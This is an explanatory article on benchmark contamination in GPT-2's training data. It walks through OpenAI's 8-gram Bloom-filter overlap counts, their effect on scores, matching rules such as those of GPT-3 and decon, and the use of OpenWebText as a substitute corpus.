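Only the GPT-4o result on paid text is clearly above chance. It is evidence that the model had seen some of that text, but Rosenblat and colleagues call it preliminary. Only five of the books in the GPT-4o test came out after the model's cutoff date, and draft chapters of two of those were on the publisher's platform before then. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff date, and its low scores could mean that it trained on different text or that a smaller model memorises less. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three authors, runs the publisher, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

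Rosenblat and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that GPT-4o recognised the paid text better than the free text, because the free text consists largely of chapter openings, which are written differently from the rest. When they compared the last free paragraph of each chapter with the first paid one, the scores were 0.80 and 0.74, and the difference was not statistically significant.

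The study can't show how the text got into the model. No one needed to get past the publisher's paywall, because all the books were also in LibGen, a large pirate library, and people quote passages from them on the open web. The LibGen copies probably didn't reach GPT-2, because pirated books circulate as PDF and e-book files rather than web pages. Quotations on ordinary web pages could have reached either model.

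In *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, Ishihara and Takahashi (2024) used models much closer to GPT-2, with the same design and size as GPT-2 small. They trained them from scratch on the full text of *Nikkei* articles from 2010 to 2021. The experiment measures how much paywalled text a small model repeats when that text is definitely in its training data. It doesn't test whether a scraper can pass a paywall, because the newspaper supplied the articles.

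A study of models trained on *Nikkei* articles took 1,000 articles from 2021, gave the models the free opening of each one, usually about 200 characters, and compared their continuations with the first sentence behind the paywall. On average, the text matched for less than one character, even after the models had gone through the whole collection 60 times. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and general web pages did almost as well, averaging between 0.58 and 0.88 characters, against a best of 0.95 for the *Nikkei* models.

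The longest matches differed more. The *Nikkei* models reached 25 characters after one pass through the articles and 48 after fifteen, while the general models never exceeded 19. But the 48-character match was a formulaic sentence about the day's trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The only new fact in it was the value of the trades, which the model gave as 39.6 billion yen instead of about 6.5 billion.

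Ishihara and Takahashi also tried to tell the training articles apart from 1,000 articles published in January 2023, using the probabilities the models assigned to the words. The best AUROC was about 0.60, and with only 32 words of text the method was little better than guessing. They list the small size of their models and test set among the study's limitations.

Their design would be easy to copy for GPT-2. A researcher could give the model the free opening of a newspaper article from before 2018 and check whether it continues with the paid part. A long, distinctive match would be strong evidence that WebText contained the full article, either from the newspaper's page or from a copy. The lack of a match would be very weak evidence that the article was absent, because models of this size could rarely repeat articles that were certainly in their training data.

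## How OpenAI counted the overlap between WebText and its test sets

Because OpenAI had WebText, Radford and colleagues could search it directly for test-set text in 2019, rather than infer overlap from links, dates and paywalls. Their counts are still the main direct evidence of which test items GPT-2 could have seen. They were worried because 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, had turned out to overlap with the training images, and they expected the problem to get worse as datasets grew.

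### Cutting the text into 8-grams

Radford and colleagues first simplified the text so that differences in formatting would not hide a match. They put everything in lower case, kept only letters and digits, and left a single space between words. The bakery passage from the first section would become:

the bakery on quay street shut on 2 march when a burst pipe flooded its cellar ida falk reopened it a week later

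They then cut the text into 8-grams, which are overlapping runs of eight words. The passage has 23 words, so it contains 16 of them, starting with "the bakery on quay street shut on 2" and "bakery on quay street shut on 2 march".

OpenAI processed each test set the same way as WebText's training portion, then looked up every test 8-gram and reported the percentage that occurred in WebText. If a blogger had quoted the bakery passage with "closed" in place of "shut", six of its 16 8-grams would contain the changed word and fail to match. The other ten would match, giving an overlap of 62.5%.

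Matching runs of eight words is a compromise, because shorter runs match by accident more often and longer runs miss more edited copies. The next section compares this rule with others.

### How a Bloom filter works

WebText has about 6.7 billion words and almost as many 8-grams. Stored as text at about 48 bytes each, the 8-grams would fill more than 300 GB, which is hard to search quickly. Radford and colleagues instead used Bloom filters, which take much less space because they don't store the 8-grams themselves.

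The filter consists of a long row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a string into a random-looking number, used here as a position in the row. To store an 8-gram, the program computes its position under each hash function and sets those bits to 1. To look up an 8-gram, it computes the same positions and checks whether all of those bits are 1.

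A small Bloom filter might have ten bits and three hash functions. If the first bakery 8-gram has positions 2, 5 and 9 and the second has 4, 5 and 7, storing both sets bits 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 to 1. If a test 8-gram has positions 1, 4 and 9, the program never stored it, because storing it would have set bit 1. If another has positions 2, 4 and 7, all three bits are 1, so the program reports a match even though it never stored that 8-gram. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an 8-gram that is in the corpus, but it sometimes reports one that isn't.

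The rate of these false positives depends on the size of the row. Suppose the filter has M bits and k hash functions and holds m items. The chance that a given bit is still 0 after all the items have gone in is about e^(−mk/M). A false positive requires k bits that are all 1, so its probability is

p ≈ (1 − e^(−mk/M))^k

Adding hash functions means that more bits have to agree, but it also fills the row faster. The best compromise is k = (M/m) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits set, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) shows. Each of the k checks is then like a coin toss, and p = 2^(−k). Solving for the number of hash functions and the number of bits per item gives

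k = log₂(1/p)

M/m = k / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × log₂(1/p)

*Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), a set of lecture notes, applies the same formula to a list of 10 million malicious web addresses. With a false-positive rate of 10%, storing the list takes about 5 bits per address.

Radford and colleagues wanted a false positive rate of at most 1 in 100 million. The base-2 logarithm of 100 million is about 26.6, so an optimally sized Bloom filter needs 27 hash functions and about 38 bits per 8-gram. That is about 32 GB for all of WebText, roughly a tenth of the space the 8-grams would take as text. The real figure should be lower, because a repeated 8-gram sets the same bits again. The paper doesn't give the size of the filters or the number of hash functions, so these figures come from the formula.

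To check the filter, Radford and colleagues generated a million strings, presumably random ones, and the filter reported none of them as present. A million strings is too few to confirm the false-positive rate they were aiming for, which was 1 in 100 million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when a drug trial records no side effects. If an event never happens in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. A million strings with no matches therefore shows only that the false-positive rate is below about 3 in a million, which is 300 times the target. Confirming the target would have taken about 300 million strings with no matches.

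But the looser bound is good enough. The One Billion Word Benchmark's test set has 159,658 words, so even at 3 in a million, the filter would produce at most about half a false 8-gram match on average, while the true matches number in the thousands.

The larger source of error is real matches that don't indicate a leak. An 8-gram like "at the end of the day it is" can occur on thousands of pages by people who never saw the test. Radford and colleagues checked some of the overlaps by hand and found many common phrases like this, along with longer matches that came from duplicated text. They did not say how many there were of each.

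### The overlap table

Radford and colleagues counted the overlap between WebText and the test portions of six benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts text. They also counted the overlap between each test portion and the benchmark's own training portion, which researchers normally train a model on before testing it.

| Benchmark | Contents | Test 8-grams found in its own training portion | Test 8-grams found in WebText |
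|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | *Wall Street Journal* articles | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | Wikipedia, with its markup | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | Wikipedia, cleaned | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles, a larger set | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | News sentences | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| Average | | 5.9% | 3.2% |

Four of the six test sets come from Wikipedia, which OpenAI had removed from WebText. They still overlap with WebText by 1.6% to 6.3%. Some of that overlap must come from quotation and copying, and some from stock phrases, but the table doesn't separate the two.

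A test set can overlap more with its own benchmark's training set than with a corpus of 6.7 billion words, even though the benchmark's creators meant to keep training and test data separate. The One Billion Word Benchmark shows how this happens. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) describe starting with 2.9 billion words of text and deleting repeated sentences, which left about 0.8 billion words. They then shuffled the sentences and set some aside for testing, so sentences from one news story could end up in both the training and test sets.

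They also seem to have deleted only exact repeats. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found two copies of a sentence about someone who left for California in 1979, which differ by a comma and a space. A program that compares sentences character by character keeps both, but once Radford and colleagues removed the punctuation, every 8-gram in one copy matched the other.

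One article in the WikiText-103 test set is also in its training set. Because the test set has only 60 articles, that article alone accounts for an overlap of at least 1.6%. Radford and colleagues attribute much of the remaining overlap to Wikipedia editors reusing paragraphs across related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War.

The comparison with the training portions is useful because GPT-2 was evaluated against models trained on them. Where a benchmark's own training portion overlaps more with the test set than WebText does, those models had more leaked text in their training data than GPT-2 did. For WikiText-2 and text8, WebText has the larger overlap. The comparison doesn't show whether an overlap of 3% is harmless, only that researchers were already using benchmarks with larger overlaps.

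A rough calculation shows that leakage can't explain GPT-2's lead on WikiText-2. The largest model had a perplexity of 18.34, or about 4.20 bits per word, while the best earlier result was 39.14. Suppose 1.63% of the words were leaked, GPT-2 predicted them perfectly, and they would otherwise have been as hard as the average word. The remaining words then averaged 4.27 bits, so the perplexity without the leak would have been about 19.3. Even if no matching 8-gram overlapped another, so that the matches covered eight times as many words, the corrected perplexity would be about 28.

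GPT-2's lead is smaller on WikiText-103, where its perplexity was 17.48 against an earlier best of 18.3. If it had perfectly memorized 2.42% of the words, its perplexity on the rest would be about 18.8, worse than the earlier record. GPT-2 almost certainly didn't memorize all of those words, and the earlier model's training set overlapped the test set almost four times as much. Still, an overlap of this size could account for a lead of 0.8.

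### Tests made from books and news

For three other benchmarks, Radford and colleagues looked at how the overlap related to the scores, or changed what they reported because of it.

Training on the source book leaks the answers to a gap-filling test like the Children's Book Test, because the book contains the missing words in place. Radford and colleagues sensibly switched to the validation portion after finding *The Jungle Book* in WebText, though they gave no figure for the validation portion's overlap. GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on names.

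LAMBADA has the same weakness, since any page that contains one of its passages also contains the last word, which the model must predict. According to *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), the test set has 5,153 passages from 1,332 novels, averaging 75 tokens each. Radford and colleagues found an average overlap of 1.2%, with significant overlap in only about 1 passage in 200 (about 26 passages). GPT-2's perplexity was about 2 points lower on passages with more than 15% overlap. In a passage of average length, 15% is about ten 8-grams, or a shared run of about 17 words if the 8-grams are consecutive.

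OpenAI then dropped every passage with any overlap and scored the rest. Accuracy went from 63.2% to 62.9%, and perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7. This is the best evidence in their study, because it measures the effect on the score and also removes passages whose only match was a stock phrase. The size of the change is also plausible, because GPT-2 would have gained half a percentage point if it had got all 26 heavily overlapping passages right purely from memory.

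Another decision affected the LAMBADA score far more. Radford and colleagues raised GPT-2's accuracy by more than ten points, from 52.66%, by stopping it from answering with very common words, which rarely end a sentence.

The third benchmark is CoQA, which is scored by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that measures how many words the model's answer shares with a human's. GPT-2 scored 55 overall. About 15% of the news documents were already in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those.

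That 3-point difference is based on few questions. *CoQA* (2018) describes a development set with 100 documents for each kind of source. If Radford and colleagues counted the overlap in that set, where they measured GPT-2's score, 15% is 15 news documents with about 15 questions each, or about 225 questions. Most answers are either nearly right or quite wrong, so an average over 225 of them varies by about 3 points by chance alone.

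Radford and colleagues also estimated that overlap added 0.5 to 1.0 points to GPT-2's CoQA score across the five kinds of document. A gain of 3 points on 15% of the news documents raises the news score by about 0.45 points, so the other kinds, which include passages from out-of-copyright novels and school English exams, must have gained at least as much on average. The paper gives no overlap figures for those kinds.

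### A worst case for the Winograd score

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the original example, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". "They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. To test a language model, a researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate and picks the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) introduced this method and reached 63.7% on the standard set of 273 problems. Radford and colleagues used the same method and got 70.70%.

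OpenAI found that only 10 schemata in the Winograd Schema Challenge shared any 8-gram with WebText. Two of these matches were spurious. Of the other eight schemata, only one appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

It makes sense that so few matches gave away the answer. The first eight words of the permit example, up to "permit", are the same in both versions of the sentence. A page that contains them counts as a match, but those words don't show which version the page contains or what "they" means. Many pages also quote a schema when discussing how hard it is for computers, and some of them never give the solution.

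The low count also makes it almost certain that WebText didn't include the whole collection of schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the collection had been on a public web page for years before the cutoff. If WebText had included that page intact, nearly every schema should have matched. The page's absence was partly luck. Trinh and Le had found a Common Crawl document containing part of a related set of pronoun problems, and had to remove it.

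Radford and colleagues didn't recalculate the Winograd score without the eight affected schemata. GPT-2's score of 70.70% on 273 problems means 193 correct answers, 19 more than the 174 implied by Trinh and Le's 63.7%. The eight schemata cover at most 16 problems, counting both sentences of each pair, so GPT-2 would still be ahead if all of them were marked wrong.

| Treatment of GPT-2's answers | Right | Out of | Accuracy |
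|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 193 | 273 | 70.7% |
| Count both problems of the one given-away schema as wrong | 191 | 273 | 70.0% |
| Count half of the 16 affected problems as wrong | 185 | 273 | 67.8% |
| Count all 16 as wrong | 177 | 273 | 64.8% |
| Leave out all 16, assuming GPT-2 had them right | 177 | 257 | 68.9% |
| Earlier best, Trinh and Le | 174 | 273 | 63.7% |

The second and third rows are the realistic ones, because a model that had never seen the 16 problems would still get about half of them right by guessing between the two possible answers. Counting all 16 as wrong assumes that GPT-2 got every one right, did so only because of the leak, and would otherwise have done worse than chance. Even then, it stays ahead by three problems. It loses the lead only if the two spurious schemata are also counted as wrong, which leaves it with 173 correct answers.

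The overlap that Radford and colleagues found can't account for the whole gain, though in the extreme case it could account for most of it. This holds only for leaks that an 8-gram search can find, and a page that retold a schema with other names might not match at all. A later section covers follow-up research on how overlap affects Winograd-style tests.

The small size of the test is a bigger problem than the leak. With 273 problems, a score of 70% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The 7-point gain is less than twice the standard error of the difference if the two scores are treated as independent. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, which Radford and colleagues recommend on this point, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) calculated that a program guessing at random has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%. Among ten such programs, the chance that at least one does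 so is more than one in three.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two names in the 131 problems where the sentence still made sense afterwards, which reverses the right answer. The second-largest GPT-2 model's accuracy on these problems fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, or eight fewer correct answers. They took this as a sign that models rely on quirks of particular names. Leaked sentences would also cause a drop, because a swapped sentence no longer matches the copy on the web, but WebText contains so few of the schemata that leakage can explain at most part of it.

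### How far "small but consistent" holds

Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gives "a small but consistent benefit to reported results". "Small" is well supported for the benchmarks they examined. Removing the overlap lowered the LAMBADA score by 0.3 points, and they estimated that overlap raised the CoQA score by a point or less. On the Winograd problems, a realistic correction lowers the score by one to three points.

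OpenAI had less evidence for calling the benefit "consistent". They measured an effect on the score for only two benchmarks, LAMBADA and CoQA, and in both cases it favoured GPT-2. For the six in the table they counted matching 8-grams but didn't compare the scores with and without them. They gave no overlap figure for their summarisation test, which uses articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. CoQA's news documents also come from CNN, and about 15% of those were in WebText, so a similar share of the CNN articles in the summarisation test may well have been there too. GPT-2's summaries were poor anyway, so a leak would hardly change the verdict on them, but it could matter more to anyone who uses those articles to measure perplexity.

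"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also checks for overlap with Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. None of the 30 questions that GPT-2 answered most confidently appear in WebText by the 8-gram procedure. Fourteen of the 30 are exactly eight words long, so each contains a single 8-gram. A page containing one of these questions with a word changed or added in the middle would not have counted as a match.

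The same average overlap can also describe very different situations. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with 100 8-grams. If WebText contains 32 items in full and nothing from the others, the overlap is 3.2%. If it contains three or four stock phrases from every item but no item in full, the overlap is about the same. A model could have memorised 32 answers in the first case and none in the second. Only the LAMBADA results include a rough breakdown, and they are closer to the second case. Readers can't tell which case applies to the Penn Treebank or WikiText-2. The average can also hide leaks that fall mostly in one subgroup, which was a risk with the dream reports too.

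Radford and colleagues also argue against memorisation by showing that GPT-2 predicted the 5% of WebText they had held out about as well as it predicted its training text, and that both results improved together as the models grew. A model that relied heavily on memorised text would do much better on its training pages. This is good evidence about WebText as a whole, but the comparison also averages over millions of pages, so the gap would barely change if GPT-2 had memorised a few hundred of them word for word. If de-duplication missed near-copies, the held-out text would also contain copies of some training pages, which would make the gap look smaller than it should.

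The procedure would be simple to repeat for any other test set if OpenAI had released a Bloom filter built from WebText, which it could have done without publishing the pages. It hasn't, so anyone who wants a count for a benchmark that isn't in the 2019 paper has to decide what counts as a match and then search a substitute corpus.

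## Choosing a rule for what counts as a match

A search for test items in a corpus needs a rule for how alike two texts must be to count as a match. A strict rule misses edited or reformatted leaks, and a loose rule reports ordinary phrases as leaks. Most published rules come from developers who want to delete test items from their own training data, so a false alarm makes them lose good text. A researcher testing GPT-2 can't delete anything from its training data, so a false alarm takes only a few minutes of reading, while a missed leak can spoil the result. A rule borrowed from a model developer is therefore usually too strict for this purpose.

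### Words, tokens and normalisation

OpenAI's check for GPT-2 compared runs of eight words. Many newer checks compare tokens, because developers have to split their corpora into tokens anyway. GPT-2's tokens average about 4.2 bytes and English words about 6, counting the space, so eight tokens cover fewer than six words and 13 tokens cover about nine. Tokens also change with formatting. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "The" and "the", so a program that compares raw tokens misses matches where capitalization differs.

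Normalisation removes such differences before the comparison, and the right amount depends on the material. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, describes merging variant spellings of Arabic letters and dropping short-vowel marks. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model that writes mathematical proofs, describes replacing each theorem's name with a neutral label, so that a renamed copy still matches.

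Too much normalisation can erase what a test measures. For *MixtureVitae* (2025), a public training corpus, the developers deleted common English words such as "the" before comparing texts. That helps with trivia questions, but grammar tests often depend on those words. "The keys was lost" and "the keys were lost" become identical once "was" and "were" are gone. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-3, GPT-2's larger 2020 successor. In one test, the model had to remove stray punctuation from inside a word, but the overlap check ignored punctuation, so it wrongly flagged 86% of the items.

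### How long a run to compare

A text of L words contains L − n + 1 runs of n words (n-grams), or none if it has fewer than n words. A 20-word sentence therefore has thirteen 8-grams and eight 13-grams, and a 5-word sentence has neither. Changing one word breaks up to n of the runs, so edits disrupt matching more when the runs are long.

Two writers rarely produce the same long run of tokens by accident. *Tmax* (2026), which trains models to work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if it shares a single run of 13 tokens with a test task, a length chosen to avoid spurious matches. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) combines two lengths. It flags a training text for one shared 13-gram, unless that 13-gram is on a list of common phrases. If no 13-gram matches, it counts shared 7-grams and divides by the number of 7-grams in the shorter text, which catches copies with scattered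 edits.

Because of these choices, overlap figures from different studies are seldom directly comparable. Braun makes this point about OpenAI's check for GPT-3 and the study of C4, which used different run lengths and normalisation.

### How much of the item has to match

Consider this 20-word test sentence:

"The keys that the porter left on the shelf beside the old radiator were missing when the guests came down."

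Suppose a web page contains the sentence with its twelfth word, "old", changed to "cold". Every 13-gram in the sentence includes the twelfth word, so all eight fail to match. Eight of the thirteen 8-grams also include it, which leaves five that match. Those five begin at words 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13, and together they cover every word except the changed one.

Now suppose an unrelated page happens to share only the first eight words. Different rules treat the two pages very differently:

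| Rule | Edited copy | Chance match of eight words |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shared 8-gram | Match | Match |
| At least one shared 13-gram | No match | No match |
| Share of the item's 8-grams | 5 of 13 (38%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Share of words inside a shared 8-gram | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Longest shared run | 11 words (55%) | 8 words (40%) |
| Exact search for the whole sentence | No match | No match |

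The share of matching words separates the two pages best. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) used a rule of this kind for a cybersecurity model, flagging an item if more than half of its tokens lined up with a piece of training text. Meta set the limit at 80% when it checked its Llama 2 models in 2023. Either limit would flag the edited copy but not the chance match.

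The longest shared run separates the pages less clearly here, but it has to come from one place. If a program instead adds up matching words across a whole corpus, stock phrases from twenty unrelated pages can make an item look leaked. OpenAI's Bloom filter for GPT-2 could not properly find the longest run, because it recorded that an 8-gram was somewhere in WebText but not on which page.

### OpenAI's two rules for GPT-3, and the bug

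OpenAI first tried to delete test items from GPT-3's training data by searching it for 13-grams that also occurred in its benchmarks, ignoring case and punctuation. Initially, a single match removed the whole document. This deleted entire books, for instance when a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line from them. OpenAI then switched to removing the matching words and a window of 200 characters around them, which split the document into pieces. It discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters and dropped any document that broke into more than ten pieces.

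OpenAI also exempted any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. A researcher testing GPT-2 should not copy this exemption. If bloggers had quoted a test sentence on a dozen sites, the exemption would cover it, even though models are most likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data.

A bug made the deletion program fail on long documents such as books, and OpenAI discovered this only in a later check, when retraining the model would have cost too much. Four Wikipedia-based benchmarks and the Children's Book Test were almost entirely in the training data, so OpenAI did not report scores on them. It kept the Penn Treebank, which was unaffected because of its age. This is a good reason to search the finished corpus even when its makers describe a careful clean-up.

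For the later check, OpenAI used a much looser rule because it now wanted a set of items that were almost certainly clean. It counted an item as "dirty" if the item shared even one n-gram with the training data. For each benchmark, OpenAI set n to the 5th percentile of item length in words, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13. In about a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items counted as dirty.

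With n set to 9, the check flagged 164 of the 273 Winograd problems. OpenAI had found only 10 schemata in WebText, or at most about 20 problems, when it counted any shared 8-gram as a match. The two rules are similar enough that most of the difference must come from the corpora. GPT-3's training corpus included a large part of Common Crawl and did contain 132 of the schemata, though in a different format from OpenAI's prompts.

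### Passage, question and answer

The loose rule was most misleading on reading tests, flagging more than 90% of the items in QuAC, DROP and SQuAD 2. OpenAI checked a sample of the matches by hand. In every one, the training data contained the source passage but not the question or the answer, so the model had gained very little.

The same thing probably happened when *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) searched about 155 million English web documents for test items by comparing runs of 8 to 13 words. It found matches in 34,969 documents, or about 0.02%. The largest share came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

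The obvious fix is to search for the passage, the question and the answer separately. The Allen Institute for AI's free tool, decon, does this. An appendix to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report on its language models, explains the procedure.

The tool splits every test item into its parts and stores all their n-grams in an index. It then reads through the training documents, looking up n-grams at intervals. When it finds one from a test question, it extends the match to the left and right and stops checking that question only after 11 misses, so a few edited words don't end the match.

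Next, decon scores the overlap by weight instead of by count:

overlap = (total weight of the item's n-grams that the document shares) ÷ (total weight of all the item's n-grams)

An n-gram's weight is its inverse document frequency, which is higher when fewer documents contain it. Suppose a question has four n-grams, two common ones with weight 1 and two rare ones with weight 4. A page with only the common ones scores 2/10, or 20%, and a page with only the rare ones scores 80%. A plain count would give both pages 50%.

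Finally, decon combines the scores for the parts. For an item with a question, an answer and a passage, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The newspaper page about the flooded bakery in the first section would score 0.1. The worksheet that reprints the passage and the question but leaves the answer blank would score 0.8, and the one with the answer filled in would score 1.0. If a question has fewer than 20 different n-grams, decon moves some of its weight to the other parts, since a match on a few words is weaker evidence.

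One of the tool's formulas in the appendix seems to be wrong. According to the text, short matches have to be closer than long ones, but the formula leaves a short match's score unchanged and multiplies a long match's score by 0.8. The setting's name, "perfect_match_decay_start", suggests that the factor should apply to the threshold instead. Matches of up to 20 tokens would then have to be perfect, and the required overlap would fall to 80% at 50 tokens.

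### How developers used decon in 2026

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it scanned all its training data with decon. It lengthened the runs for questions from the default of 5 tokens to 8 and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. The scan found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents for the benchmarks on which the team reports results. About 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95, so most were nearly exact copies, and moving the threshold slightly would have changed little. Two related sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches.

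*FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web text, reports far fewer. In about 62 million documents, decon flagged 243, which contained 517 items from nine benchmarks. At that rate, a corpus the size of WebText would have about 30 flagged documents. This is only a rough guide, because the FLUX corpus comes from web crawls of late 2025, when all nine benchmarks had been online for years.

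Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar weighted score in *IronLLM* to check for leakage in a small model for robots and cars. They counted an item as leaked if it scored at least 0.8 or if the overlap on the answer alone reached 0.5, and they settled borderline cases partly by hand.

The next table applies these rules to the edited sentence about the porter's keys, treating words as tokens and all n-grams as equally rare.

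| Check | Run length | Condition for a leak | Catches the edited sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 8 to 13 words | One shared run | Only if n is 11 or less |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | 13, then 7 | One 13-gram, or a large share of 7-grams | Depends on the limit (50% of 7-grams match) |
| *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* | 8 | More than half of the tokens | Yes (95%) |
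| *Tmax* | 13 tokens | One shared run | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 | Weighted score of 0.8 | No (69%), unless a person reviews it |
| *Jais 3* | 8 tokens | Weighted score of 0.8 | No (38%) |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens | Weighted score of 0.85 | No (38%) |

Most recent rules miss copies that a person would recognise at once. That is acceptable for a developer cleaning trillions of tokens, but a researcher with a single test set can list every shared 8-gram and read the results.

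### Items too short for n-grams

Linguists often test grammar with sentences like "The boys near Ida laughs." That sentence has only five words, so a program that counts 8-grams will find no overlap for a test made of such sentences, even if the whole test is in the corpus. In its check for GPT-3, OpenAI left out ordinary items of fewer than eight words. For word puzzles it used matches as short as 2-grams, which produced false alarms. In the test of spelling words backwards, the matches were mostly palindromes such as "kayak = kayak".

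Developers who want few false alarms also set a minimum length. For ordinary mathematics problems, *daVinci-Prover* requires an exact match of the complete statement and at least 12 content tokens, a length few grammar sentences would reach.

The best remedy is to search for each whole sentence, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This is practical even on very large collections, since *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers exact search over 45.6 TB of text, more than a thousand times the size of WebText. Matches can be hard to interpret, because a short, ordinary sentence such as "The boys near Ida laugh" could appear in any story by chance.

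Grammar tests provide a way around this, since they often pair a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Hardly anyone writes "The boys near Ida laughs" by accident, so the incorrect sentences are better to search for. Finding two or more items from the test on a single page is even stronger evidence. Reading the original page as well as the normalised text helps, because linguists mark incorrect sentences with an asterisk, which reveals the answer.

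### Paraphrases and translations

All these rules compare wording, so they miss reworded questions. None of the rules in the table would catch the reworded bakery question in the first section. Braun cites evidence that paraphrased test items escape n-gram checks and still raise scores. The K2 Team acknowledges that its scan can't find paraphrased or translated items, so its low rates, at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset, apply only to near-copies.

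Some methods of choosing training data could make this worse. *FLUX* trained a filter to favour pages similar in meaning to the practice items of the same nine benchmarks, so a paraphrased test question that decon had missed would have had a better than average chance of staying in the training data.

N-gram matching can miss translated test items, so when Idahl and colleagues built a corpus by translating English web pages into 36 languages, they ran their check on the English originals. Matches in one language can also mislead. OpenAI's check for GPT-3 flagged a quarter of the examples in a German–English translation test, but the matches were mostly news snippets in one language, and none included the translation.

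Translation is a smaller worry for GPT-2 because WebText is almost entirely in English. It can still matter when a test's makers did their own English translation of a text, such as a French novel, that already had a published one. A search for the test's wording would miss the published translation, so the researcher should search for that too.

### Searching by meaning

Embedding search is the usual answer to paraphrase. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

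cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

Yang and colleagues used this method to look for test questions among their model's fine-tuning instructions. They took every pair with a similarity above 0.8, had a language model judge whether it was a real match, and then had people check the result. A test question counted as leaked only if an instruction had the same meaning and tested the same thing.

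Those extra steps are necessary because embeddings reflect topic more than detail. "Could a customer have bought bread there on 15 March?" would be very close to the bakery question about 5 March, but the answer is yes, because the bakery had reopened by then. The two sentences of a Winograd schema would also be close, as would the correct and incorrect versions of a grammar sentence. For tests that depend on one word, embedding search can find the right page but can't show whether that page gives away the answer.

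The other drawback is the computation and storage required, which is probably why Yang and colleagues searched only their fine-tuning data and not the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Splitting that much text into passages of 128 tokens gives about 48 billion embeddings. At 768 numbers of four bytes each, a common size, they would take up almost 150 TB. WebText, at about 9.5 billion tokens, would yield some 74 million embeddings and need about 230 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

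Passages of 128 tokens are too long for grammar items, however, because a five-word sentence barely affects the embedding of the paragraph around it. It is better to embed single sentences, though this requires several times as many embeddings. Reading the five nearest sentences for each of 300 test items means reading 1,500 sentences, which takes roughly a day.

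## Checking a test set against OpenWebText

After choosing a rule for what counts as a match, a researcher needs a corpus to search. WebText isn't available, so most people use OpenWebText, a public imitation that students at Brown University built in 2019. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2020) offer all of it as a single 12.9 GB download.

### How OpenWebText differs from WebText

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, OpenWebText's builders started from the links in all Reddit posts and removed repeated links and links to anything other than web pages. They downloaded the rest, extracted the text with the Newspaper program, and used Facebook's FastText to find and remove non-English pages. They then deleted near-duplicates, followed by documents with fewer than 128 tokens, which left 8,013,769 documents and 40 GB of text.

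Those totals are almost the same as WebText's, but two pipelines can reach the same total with different pages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, an analysis of ten large corpora, consider it unclear how similar the two are. The known differences affect a search in different ways:

| | WebText | OpenWebText | Effect on a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Posts, perhaps also comments | Posts only | May miss pages that people linked only in comments |
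| Karma | At least 3 | No threshold mentioned | May find pages that Reddit users ignored |
| Last links | December 2017 | December 2017 | None |
| Download | Before 14 February 2019 | After that date | Misses deleted pages, finds text that sites added later |
| Text extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper | May cut the same page differently |
| Shortest document | Perhaps 40 tokens | 128 tokens | Misses short pages |
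| Wikipedia | Removed | No removal mentioned | May find Wikipedia articles that WebText lacked |

The end date for OpenWebText comes from the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later and larger corpus.

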